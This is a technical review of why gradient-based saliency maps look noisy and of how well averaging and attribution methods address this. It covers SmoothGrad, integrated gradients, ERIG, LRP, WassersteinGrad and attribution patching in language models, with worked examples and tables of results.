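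With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, each weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2 per cent of the time. Their average has the right sign 99.9 per cent of the time, because averaging reduces the noise to 0.01. A classifier that uses only this average is therefore nearly perfect without the strong feature. Its gradient is spread evenly over 10,000 features, and removing any hundred of them would barely change its accuracy. If the features were pixels with different strengths and signs in no particular order, the saliency map would look like static while accurately showing what the classifier uses.

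Shifting every weak feature by only 0.06 against the label reverses the average and reduces the same classifier's accuracy to about 0.1 per cent.

Tsipras and colleagues found similar behaviour in a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten fives from sevens. After standard training, it gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label. After adversarial training, it ignored pixels whose correlation with the label was below a certain threshold. They point out that with limited training data, some weak correlations may be due to chance. The classifier uses such pixels too, but they won't help it classify new images.

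### Responding to features that are not in the image

If large gradients mark the features that matter, the pixels with the largest gradients should be more useful for predicting the class than those with the smallest. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested this in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* They ranked the pixels of each image by gradient magnitude and made two datasets, one with only the top-ranked pixels and one with only the bottom-ranked pixels. They then trained a new network on each and compared accuracies.

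For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the bottom-ranked pixels gave higher accuracy than the top-ranked ones whenever the datasets kept less than 40 per cent of the pixels. The gradient ranking did better for simple fully connected networks on photographs of house numbers, but no better than a random ranking on Fashion-MNIST. Kim and colleagues had also found plain gradients no better than a random ranking in a related test on CIFAR-10, in which they removed the top-ranked pixels and retrained the network. Accuracy, averaged over several amounts of removal, was 0.557 for the gradient ranking and 0.556 for the random one.

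Retraining measures whether the remaining pixels carry information about the class, which is not quite the same as whether the original network used them. The positions of the pixels can also reveal the class, because they depend on the original network's prediction. Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew which part of each image was informative. Each image has a top half and a bottom half. One half contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a simple drawing unrelated to the class. The digit is equally likely to be in either half.

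The networks were almost never wrong, and erasing the drawing hardly ever changed their predictions. Still, the gradients of standard networks highlighted the drawing as well as the digit. When Shah and colleagues put the digit at the top of every image, the gradients highlighted only the digit. They concluded that gradients also mark places where the deciding feature appears in other images, and called this effect "feature leakage".

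A smaller example shows why. Each input is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five is either 1 or −1, the other nine are 0, and the label is the sign of the nonzero number. A network can solve the task by using the sum of the first five numbers as its score. The gradient of this score is 1 for all five, whichever one is nonzero. This gradient is correct, since raising any of the five would raise the score, but it doesn't show which one produced the score. Shah and colleagues found that standard ReLU networks with one hidden layer give equal weight to all five, although they could have learned to do otherwise.

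Adversarially trained networks highlighted only the nonzero number. With changes of up to 0.35 per number, an attacker can lower the sum from 1 to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75, so adding up no longer works. Thresholds solve the problem. For instance, the sum over the first five numbers of

ReLU(xᵢ − 0.5) − ReLU(−xᵢ − 0.5)

ignores any number between −0.5 and 0.5. Under the same attack, the nonzero number falls to 0.65 and still gives a positive score of 0.15, while the others stay below the threshold. This is the kind of filtering that Kim and colleagues say standard networks lack.

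In the version of BlockMNIST with the digit always at the top, the drawing was as irrelevant as the random patch in their experiment, but the gradients of a standard ResNet-18 were small on the drawing. Shared weights can therefore produce gradients on an irrelevant region, but these aren't always strong. The simple drawing may leave most digit-detecting units off, whereas a random patch contains edges in every direction, which could activate them. Shah and colleagues also penalized large weights during training, which shrinks weights that serve no purpose.

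### Cleaner gradients after adversarial training

Tsipras and colleagues also compared the loss gradients of standard and adversarially trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while those of the adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features people would recognize. The researchers did nothing to the gradients except scale and clip them for display, and they called the experiments exploratory. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a 2020 review, notes that such claims rest mostly on pictures and that confirming them would require studies with human subjects.

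In 2026, Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate saliency maps from 1 to 5 without knowing which network had produced them. On whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision, the students gave maps from standard networks an average of 2.08 and maps from adversarially trained networks 2.99. But people can't tell by looking at a map whether it correctly shows what the network uses, so Bhusal and colleagues also removed the pixels that each map ranked highest and measured how much accuracy fell. In the table, the first value in each pair is for the standard network. Sparsity is the Gini index, which is 0 if all pixels have equal gradients and approaches 1 if a few pixels have nearly all of the gradient.

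| Dataset | Accuracy | Sparsity | Effect of removing top pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9%, 79.9% | 0.54, 0.74 | 0.22, 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9%, 80.5% | 0.49, 0.68 | 0.20, 0.23 |
| Imagenette | 96.3%, 70.8% | 0.51, 0.53 | 0.13, 0.13 |

Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training made the maps sparser and that people preferred them, but the maps were hardly any better at finding the pixels that mattered to the network. Shah and colleagues found that adversarial training helped considerably, but they trained new networks on the selected pixels, whereas Bhusal and colleagues tested the trained network itself. Adversarial training may therefore help gradients mark informative pixels more than it helps them mark the pixels that influence the trained network.

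Some of the sparsity comes from the kind of attack used in training. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to ε, they can change a linear classifier's score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The weights (3, 4) and (5, 0) have the same length, but their sums are 7 and 5, so the classifier with a zero weight is harder to attack. If the limit instead applies to the overall length of the change, the two are equally vulnerable. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) extended this argument to ReLU networks with one hidden layer in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. They proved that, as the data and the width grow and the allowed change shrinks, a method closely related to adversarial training selects an optimal classifier that balances a small average sum of absolute gradient values against a measure of its complexity.

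Their results with deeper networks are consistent with this. The gradients became sparser as the allowed change per pixel increased, but not when the limit applied to the overall length of the change. With a small allowed change, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 was about as accurate as after standard training, yet its gradients were much smaller and sparser. So a network can be about as accurate without much of the sensitivity that standard training produces, although the standard network may still use it.

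Sparsity can't be the whole explanation for clean gradients. Shah and colleagues' robust networks suppressed the drawing in BlockMNIST even though training limited the overall length of the perturbations. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, by Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), reports gradients that match human perception in classifiers made robust by randomized smoothing, which averages predictions over noisy copies of an image. Conversely, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained networks to have such gradients and found that this made them more robust to attack. If the noise described only infinitesimal changes, one would not expect removing it to make a network harder to attack.

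*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers an explanation that fits much of this evidence. Real images make up a tiny part of all possible arrays of pixels and can be pictured as a thin surface. Some small changes to an image lead along the surface to other realistic images, and the rest lead off it. For very small random noise, the share of the output's variation that comes from changes off the surface equals the share of the gradient's squared length that points off it. A network with a noisy gradient would then respond strongly to changes that don't occur in real images.

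On this account, the noise reflects a real sensitivity that plays no part in classifying ordinary photographs. The random patch of Kim and colleagues is an extreme case, because any change to it moves the image off the surface on which the training images lie. Standard training uses only images on the surface, so it does little to remove the sensitivity, whereas adversarial training penalizes it. Srinivas and colleagues found that networks less sensitive to changes off the surface also had gradients more like those of a generative image model.

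They also proved that the gradient of the best possible classifier is zero for pixels that carry no information about the class. But that doesn't guarantee a clean map. In the task with 10,000 weak features, every feature carries a little information, so the best classifier's gradient would be nonzero everywhere.

### Changing the gradient without changing the predictions

The softmax function, which turns class scores into probabilities, depends only on the differences between the scores. If the scores for "cat" and "dog" are 2 and 1, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, and they stay the same if the same number is added to both scores. Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out that the added number can depend on the image. Adding 50 times the value of one pixel to every score leaves all predictions the same but adds 50 to that pixel's entry in the gradient of every class score, so the saliency map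 could show little more than one bright dot.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this in a convolutional classifier. The altered network adds the same term to every score, and that term depends strongly on the units in one corner of the last pooling layer. This badly distorted the maps based on the scores but did not change those based on the probabilities.

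The gradient of a class score can't by itself prove what a network's decision depends on, because it can include a term shared by all the class scores, which doesn't affect the decision. It is less clear whether ordinary training makes shared terms large. In the final layer, the training updates for the different classes add up to zero, because the predicted probabilities and the correct labels both add up to 1. The average of the class weights therefore stays at its random starting value, or shrinks if training penalizes large weights. With 1,000 classes, this average starts about 32 times smaller than the weights of a single class. Hidden layers could still amplify the shared term, but taking the gradient of the difference between two class scores removes it.

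Gradients of the loss don't have this problem, but a ripple can change them without much effect on the loss. They are also close to zero when the network is confident, so small random effects of training can dominate them.

Srinivas and Fleuret also tested how well gradients identify the pixels that a network doesn't need. They trained four versions of a ResNet-18 with a smoothed ReLU on CIFAR-100. The first had standard training, the second had a penalty on large gradients, the third learned gradients that point towards more typical images of the class, and the fourth was trained for the opposite effect to the third. They then used each version's gradients to choose the least important pixels, replaced those pixels with the image's average colour, and fed the resulting images to the standard network.

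The standard network stayed more accurate when the gradients came from the second or third version than when they were its own. For changes this large, another network's cleaner gradient was a better guide to what the standard network could do without. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the noisy map shows which pixels the network relies on.

A cleaner map may do better partly because it removes connected areas. Grabska-Barwińska's mismatched maps showed that removing smooth patches disrupts a network less than removing scattered pixels. Repeating the test with clean maps of unrelated images would show how much of the advantage comes from identifying which pixels matter.

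## What does the noise do to attribution methods, and how much does averaging remove?

An attribution method gives each input value a share of the credit for a network's output. Many of these methods sum or average gradients from several inputs, so the noise in their maps depends on how much noise those gradients have in common.

Integrated gradients, described earlier, is the best-known case. For points on the line from a baseline b, often a black image, to the image x, it gives pixel i

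(xᵢ − bᵢ) × (average of ∂S/∂xᵢ over the points).

At every step along the line, the contributions of all the pixels add up to roughly the change in the score. According to *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, the score is nearly flat at first, then changes quickly, then levels off. On the flat parts, the contributions of different pixels must cancel one another. If one pixel contributes 0.3 and another −0.3, the total is correct, but both fluctuations still end up in the map.

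Averaging along the line may not remove these fluctuations, because they may not differ from point to point. In a ReLU network without biases, where black has the value zero, darkening an image scales the input of every unit by the same factor. No unit switches on or off, so the gradient is the same along the whole line, and averaging it over 200 points gives the same result as computing it at one. Real networks do have biases, so some units switch along the way, but neighbouring points can still share much of their noise.

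### Replacing gradients with weights

A variant from November 2026, entropy-regularized integrated gradients (ERIG), takes the change in the score at each step and divides it among the pixels. Pixel i gets the fraction

exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ),

where gᵢ is its gradient and the temperature τ controls how evenly the method spreads the credit. Flat parts of the line contribute almost nothing, because there is almost no change to divide. An earlier method, IDGI, divides the same change in proportion to gᵢ².

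The table gives results for a ResNet101 on ImageNet. The noise score is −log₁₀ of the variance measured in a map with the 3 × 3 filter described earlier, so a score one point higher means a tenth of the variance. Instability is the relative change in the map divided by the relative change in the image, taking the largest value over 50 random perturbations. Overlap compares the map with an outline of the object, and 1 is a perfect match.

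| Method | Noise score (higher is cleaner) | Instability | Insertion score | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 6.59 | 30.3 | 0.395 | 0.078 |
| SmoothGrad | 10.14 | 102.3 | 0.183 | 0.129 |
| IDGI | 9.43 | 18.7 | 0.492 | 0.021 |
| ERIG, τ = 3 | 16.81 | 1.07 | 0.489 | 0.162 |

On all six ImageNet networks for which the paper tabulates results, integrated gradients had the worst noise score of the six methods tested and ERIG had the best. Averaged over those networks, ERIG was also about 55 times as stable as the next-best method.

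These figures probably overstate the improvement, because the noise score depends on the scale of the map. If three pixels have gradients of 1, 2 and 3 and τ = 3, ERIG gives them 6, 15 and 79 per cent of the credit. If the gradients are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 instead, it gives them 33, 33 and 34 per cent, whereas IDGI gives 7, 29 and 64 per cent in both cases. When the squared gradients are far below τ, an ERIG map is therefore nearly uniform grey with a faint pattern. Doubling τ then halves the contrast of both signal and noise and raises the noise score by 0.6, but rescaling the map for display gives the same picture as before.

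The published scores suggest that many of the maps were like this. If the network's score changes by 1 between the baseline and the image, the average pixel of a 224 by 224 map receives 2 × 10⁻⁵. A noise score of 16.81 corresponds to a standard deviation of 4 × 10⁻⁹, or 0.02 per cent of that average. But the paper also reports that ERIG concentrates its weights where the network's score changes fastest as much as IDGI does, which doesn't fit a uniform map, so the effect may vary between images. A uniform background would also lower the instability, since it adds to the length of the map but hardly changes with the image.

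ERIG and IDGI have almost equal insertion scores, as one would expect, because the score depends only on the order of the pixels and both methods rank pixels by squared gradient at any single step. The better evidence for ERIG is the overlap between its maps and the object, which the paper computed after rescaling every map to run from 0 to 1. ERIG's overlap was 0.16, which is still low but twice that of integrated gradients.

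The paper also proves that the part of ERIG's instability that comes from changing weights has a bound proportional to 1/τ. The proof assumes that the gradient has a finite Lipschitz constant, but the gradient of a ReLU network does not. A large τ achieves this stability by making the weights equal. In the experiments, the noise score kept rising with τ, while the insertion score and the overlap were best near τ = 3.

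SmoothGrad's row shows why maps should not be judged by their noise. Its map had less than a thousandth of the noise variance of the integrated gradients map, but less than half the insertion score.

### What averaging leaves behind

SmoothGrad averages the gradients of n copies of an image, each with its own random noise. Suppose that the noise in one entry of each gradient has variance v, and that the noise in any two copies has correlation r. The variance of the average is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

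(nv + n(n − 1)rv)/n² = v(r + (1 − r)/n).

As n grows, the second term disappears and the first stays. No number of copies can bring the variance below rv.

| Copies | Variance left, r = 0 | Variance left, r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | v | v |
| 10 | 0.100v | 0.280v |
| 50 | 0.020v | 0.216v |
| 200 | 0.005v | 0.204v |

Smilkov and colleagues judged their maps by eye and saw little change beyond 50 copies. A correlation of r = 0.2 would explain this, because going from 50 copies to 200 would then lower the standard deviation of the noise by less than 3 per cent. But they did not measure r, and the observation doesn't prove that the noise is correlated. With r = 0, the same step would halve the standard deviation from 14 to 7 per cent of its original value, and a person might not see that change either.

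The value of r depends on the kind of noise. In the random linear model from the beginning, every copy has the same noise, so r is 1 and averaging removes none of it. The uneven pattern from a strided convolution is also the same in every copy, at least until ReLUs change what reaches the convolution. Fluctuations from units that switch on or off between copies have a low r, and averaging removes most of them.

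Noise from shattered gradients should therefore be among the easiest to average away. The earlier calculation for very wide random networks without normalization gives a rough estimate. If the added noise has a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the pixel range and the pixels have a root mean square of half the range, the gradients at two noisy copies of an image have a correlation of about 0.65 in a network with 5 layers and 0.06 in one with 50. These networks have not learned anything, so the whole gradient is noise. Averaging over 50 copies leaves about 66 per cent of the gradient's variance in the 5-layer network and 8 per cent in the 50-layer one.

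### How fast averages converge

*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) studies how quickly an average of m maps approaches its expected value. For a given image, the copies are independent, so the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. This is consistent with the limit of rv, because the average converges to the expected map, which still contains whatever noise the copies share.

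The number of copies needed also depends on the range R of possible values. By Hoeffding's inequality, an average is within t of its expected value with probability 1 − δ if

m ≥ R²·ln(2/δ)/(2t²).

For R = 1, t = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this takes 185 copies. For gradients, the only general bound on R is proportional to the product of the sizes of all the layers' weights, and this product can be enormous in a deep network.

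Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) avoids this dependence on the weights. It also works backwards through the network, but passes on shares of a unit's score instead of derivatives. In the simplest version that Binder and colleagues studied, a unit whose inputs contribute 3, 1 and −2 passes three quarters of its score to the first, one quarter to the second and nothing to the third. The shares always add up to 1, so R is 1 however large the weights are.

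To test this, Binder and colleagues computed two averages from separate sets of noisy copies of the same image and measured the distance between them, for 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks. With 100 copies, the distance for squared gradients was about 650 to 21,000 times as large as for this version of LRP, mostly because of a difference in scale. After they scaled all the averages to the same length, the distance for gradients was still 3 to 5 times as large, so gradient averages do converge more slowly. For a version of LRP that also passes on negative contributions, the factor was 1.3 to 2.1.

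### The gradient of a blurred network

SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many noisy copies of an input. Let f̄(x) be the average of f(x + ε) over the noise ε, which is a blurred version of the network f. The gradient of f̄ at x is the average of ∇f(x + ε), because differentiation and averaging can be done in either order. SmoothGrad's result therefore approaches the gradient of the blurred network as the number of copies grows.

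Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ multiplies a wave sin(ωx) in the function by exp(−σ²ω²/2). This leaves slow waves almost unchanged and removes fast ones, so it is a low-pass filter. The function x + 0.001·sin(5,000x) from the previous section has a slope of 6 at zero. After averaging, the slope there is 5.4 with σ = 0.0001 and 1.00002 with σ = 0.001.

The filter smooths the model's output as a function of the pixel values, not the image itself. It therefore doesn't blur the saliency map directly, and it leaves the static in the random linear model's map unchanged.

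Taking the gradient, as described earlier, favours fast waves. The two effects together favour frequencies near 1/σ, so the choice of σ selects a band of frequencies. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* shows that maps made with different noise levels can contradict each other for this reason. Take

f(a, b) = 0.2·sin(10a) + sin(b)

at a = b = 0. Without noise, the slopes are 2 for a and 1 for b, so a looks twice as important. With σ = 0.2, they are 0.27 and 0.98, so b looks far more important. Both answers are correct, one for tiny changes and the other for larger ones. The paper suggests either a standard way of choosing the noise level or combining maps from several levels.

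Mehrpanah and colleagues measure how far such a substitute departs from the original network using the explanation gap, the squared difference in gradients introduced earlier. For many methods no one can write down the substitute, so they use the absolute difference in expected frequency between the method's map and the plain gradient as a proxy for the gap. The table gives expected frequencies, multiplied by 10,000. The first two rows are small convolutional networks trained on Imagenette, and the last two are pretrained ImageNet models.

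| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Gap for SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ReLU | 0.390 | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.396 |
| Convolutional, smoothed ReLU | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.005 | 0.205 |
| ResNet50 | 0.263 | 0.247 | 0.017 | 0.253 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.222 | 0.221 | 0.001 | 0.221 |

SmoothGrad lowers the expected frequency of the small ReLU network by 27 per cent but hardly changes that of the network trained with smoothed ReLUs. In the smoothed network, the gradients at the noisy copies are presumably almost the same, so r is close to 1 and averaging removes little. The same may be true of the transformer. Even in the ResNet50, averaging lowers the expected frequency by only 6 per cent, so most of the grain must be common to the copies. Integrated gradients hardly changes the grain in any network, as expected if the gradients along the line share their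 noise, although multiplying by the image may also add detail.

The stand-in is a crude measure of faithfulness because two unrelated maps with the same mix of coarse and fine detail have the same expected frequency. Even a map of the wrong image could have a gap close to zero. A method with a large gap has changed the gradient, but a method may have changed the gradient even when the gap is small.

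### When attributions move

Averaging works best if the noise changes the brightness of each spot in a map but not its position. Essafouri and colleagues argue that in weather forecasting the position changes too. They used a trained model that predicts the weather over France one hour ahead, on a grid with points about 2.5 km apart, and computed the gradient of predicted rainfall around Paris with respect to high-altitude wind. They then added noise to the wind data and tracked the gradient map's centre of mass.

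At noise levels that increased the forecast error by less than 1 per cent, the centre moved by 10 to 15 km on average. When the researchers fed the forecasts back into the model to predict five hours ahead, the centre moved by about 115 km. They suggest two causes. In max pooling, a noise spike can become the largest value in its window, so the gradient passes through it instead of the original maximum. In a transformer's attention layers, which decide how much each position draws on every other, noise can redirect the gradient to different positions.

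Suppose the attribution maps for three noisy copies of an input each have one sharp peak of height 1, at positions 3, 4 and 5 respectively. Their average is a low bump of height ⅓ across all three positions. Essafouri and colleagues' method, WassersteinGrad, averages the positions instead. It treats each map as a pile of sand and finds the pile that takes the least total work to turn into all the others, where work grows with the square of the distance the sand moves. For these three maps, it gives a single sharp peak at position 4.

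The evidence that the attributions move is weaker than it looks. The grid is roughly 1,300 by 1,600 km, so moving about 1 per cent of a map's weight from one side to the other shifts the centre by 15 km. Noise that only brightened and dimmed fixed spots could cause that shift. Essafouri and colleagues also found that weight mostly moved to neighbouring places, but they inferred this by finding how to turn one map into the other with the least movement, which favours short moves whatever caused the change. The much larger shift at five hours is harder to explain this way.

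WassersteinGrad was about 21 times less sensitive to small input changes than SmoothGrad, as measured by the angle between attribution maps. But it was barely better at finding the inputs that mattered to the forecast, scoring 0.762 at five hours against SmoothGrad's 0.757, with standard errors of about 0.017.

### Gradient estimates inside language models

Researchers use activation patching to find which components of a language model produce a certain behaviour. They run the model on two prompts that differ in one detail, such as a name, copy one component's activation from one run into the other, and measure how the output changes. This gives the true effect of the swap but takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a single backward pass by multiplying each component's gradient by the difference between its two activations. The estimate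 would be exact if the output were linear in the activation.

In *RelP*, Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared attribution patching's estimates with the true effects on 100 pairs of prompts in which the model has to work out who receives an object. They also tested relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with LRP by treating certain quantities, such as the number a normalization layer divides by, as constants in the backward pass. Each pair of values in the table gives the correlation with the true effects, first for attribution patching and then for relevance patching. MLP layers are the fully connected parts of a transformer, and the residual stream is the signal that its skip connections carry.

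| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195, 0.992 | 0.979, 0.962 | 0.753, 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551, 0.993 | 0.961, 0.982 | 0.671, 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006, 0.956 | 0.461, 0.965 | 0.740, 0.853 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910, 0.952 | 0.942, 0.956 | 0.391, 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471, 0.622 | 0.395, 0.569 | 0.230, 0.549 |

Jafari and colleagues attribute the failures of attribution patching to noisy gradients in large, deep networks, citing the work on shattering. But the results don't follow depth closely. For MLP outputs, GPT-2 Small does worse than GPT-2 Medium, which has twice as many layers, and Gemma2-2B does far better than either. Jafari and colleagues also mention a more specific cause, which is that the first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small works as an extension of the word embedding, and linear estimates can be badly wrong there.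 Large errors in one layer can greatly lower a correlation even if the other estimates are good.

Even a noise-free gradient can give a poor estimate, because swapping an activation is a large change. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) splits the error into a part due to curvature, ½δᵀHδ, and a remainder, where δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the average error for the five most important components was between 7 and 69 per cent of the range of true effects. In one GPT-2 example, an attention head with the seventh-largest effect ranked 27th in the estimates.

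Most of the curvature came from the layers after the component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. On the task with names, adding the curvature term in five smaller steps lowered the error from 18 to 3 per cent for GPT-2 and from 20 to 4 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. It helped much less on factual questions, where Llama's error fell from 53 to 49 per cent.

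Integrating the gradient along the path from one activation to the other should give the exact effect if the steps are small enough. But for one model, Pythia-410M, the error on the names task was 17 per cent with 10 steps and 19 per cent with about 40. Zhang and Wang treat this as an extreme case of high curvature, but the error's failure to shrink with smaller steps suggests that something besides curvature contributes.

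The accuracy of the estimates can also differ greatly between models of the same kind. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared two models that control robots from camera images and written commands. Attribution patching estimates had a correlation of 0.946 with the true effects in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5.

Averaging over many prompts reduces only the errors that differ between prompts, for the same reason that averaging more noisy copies can't reduce the variance below rv. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that a component's error tends to recur from prompt to prompt, usually with the same sign. In a test on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80 per cent of the total error. To correct for recurring errors, they computed the true effects on a small set of prompts and subtracted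 each component's average error from the estimates for other prompts. On factual completion, this reduced the error of the averaged effects by 75 to 79 per cent. The exact measurements require a lot of computation, and they project that an analysis may need as many as a few thousand prompts to justify it.
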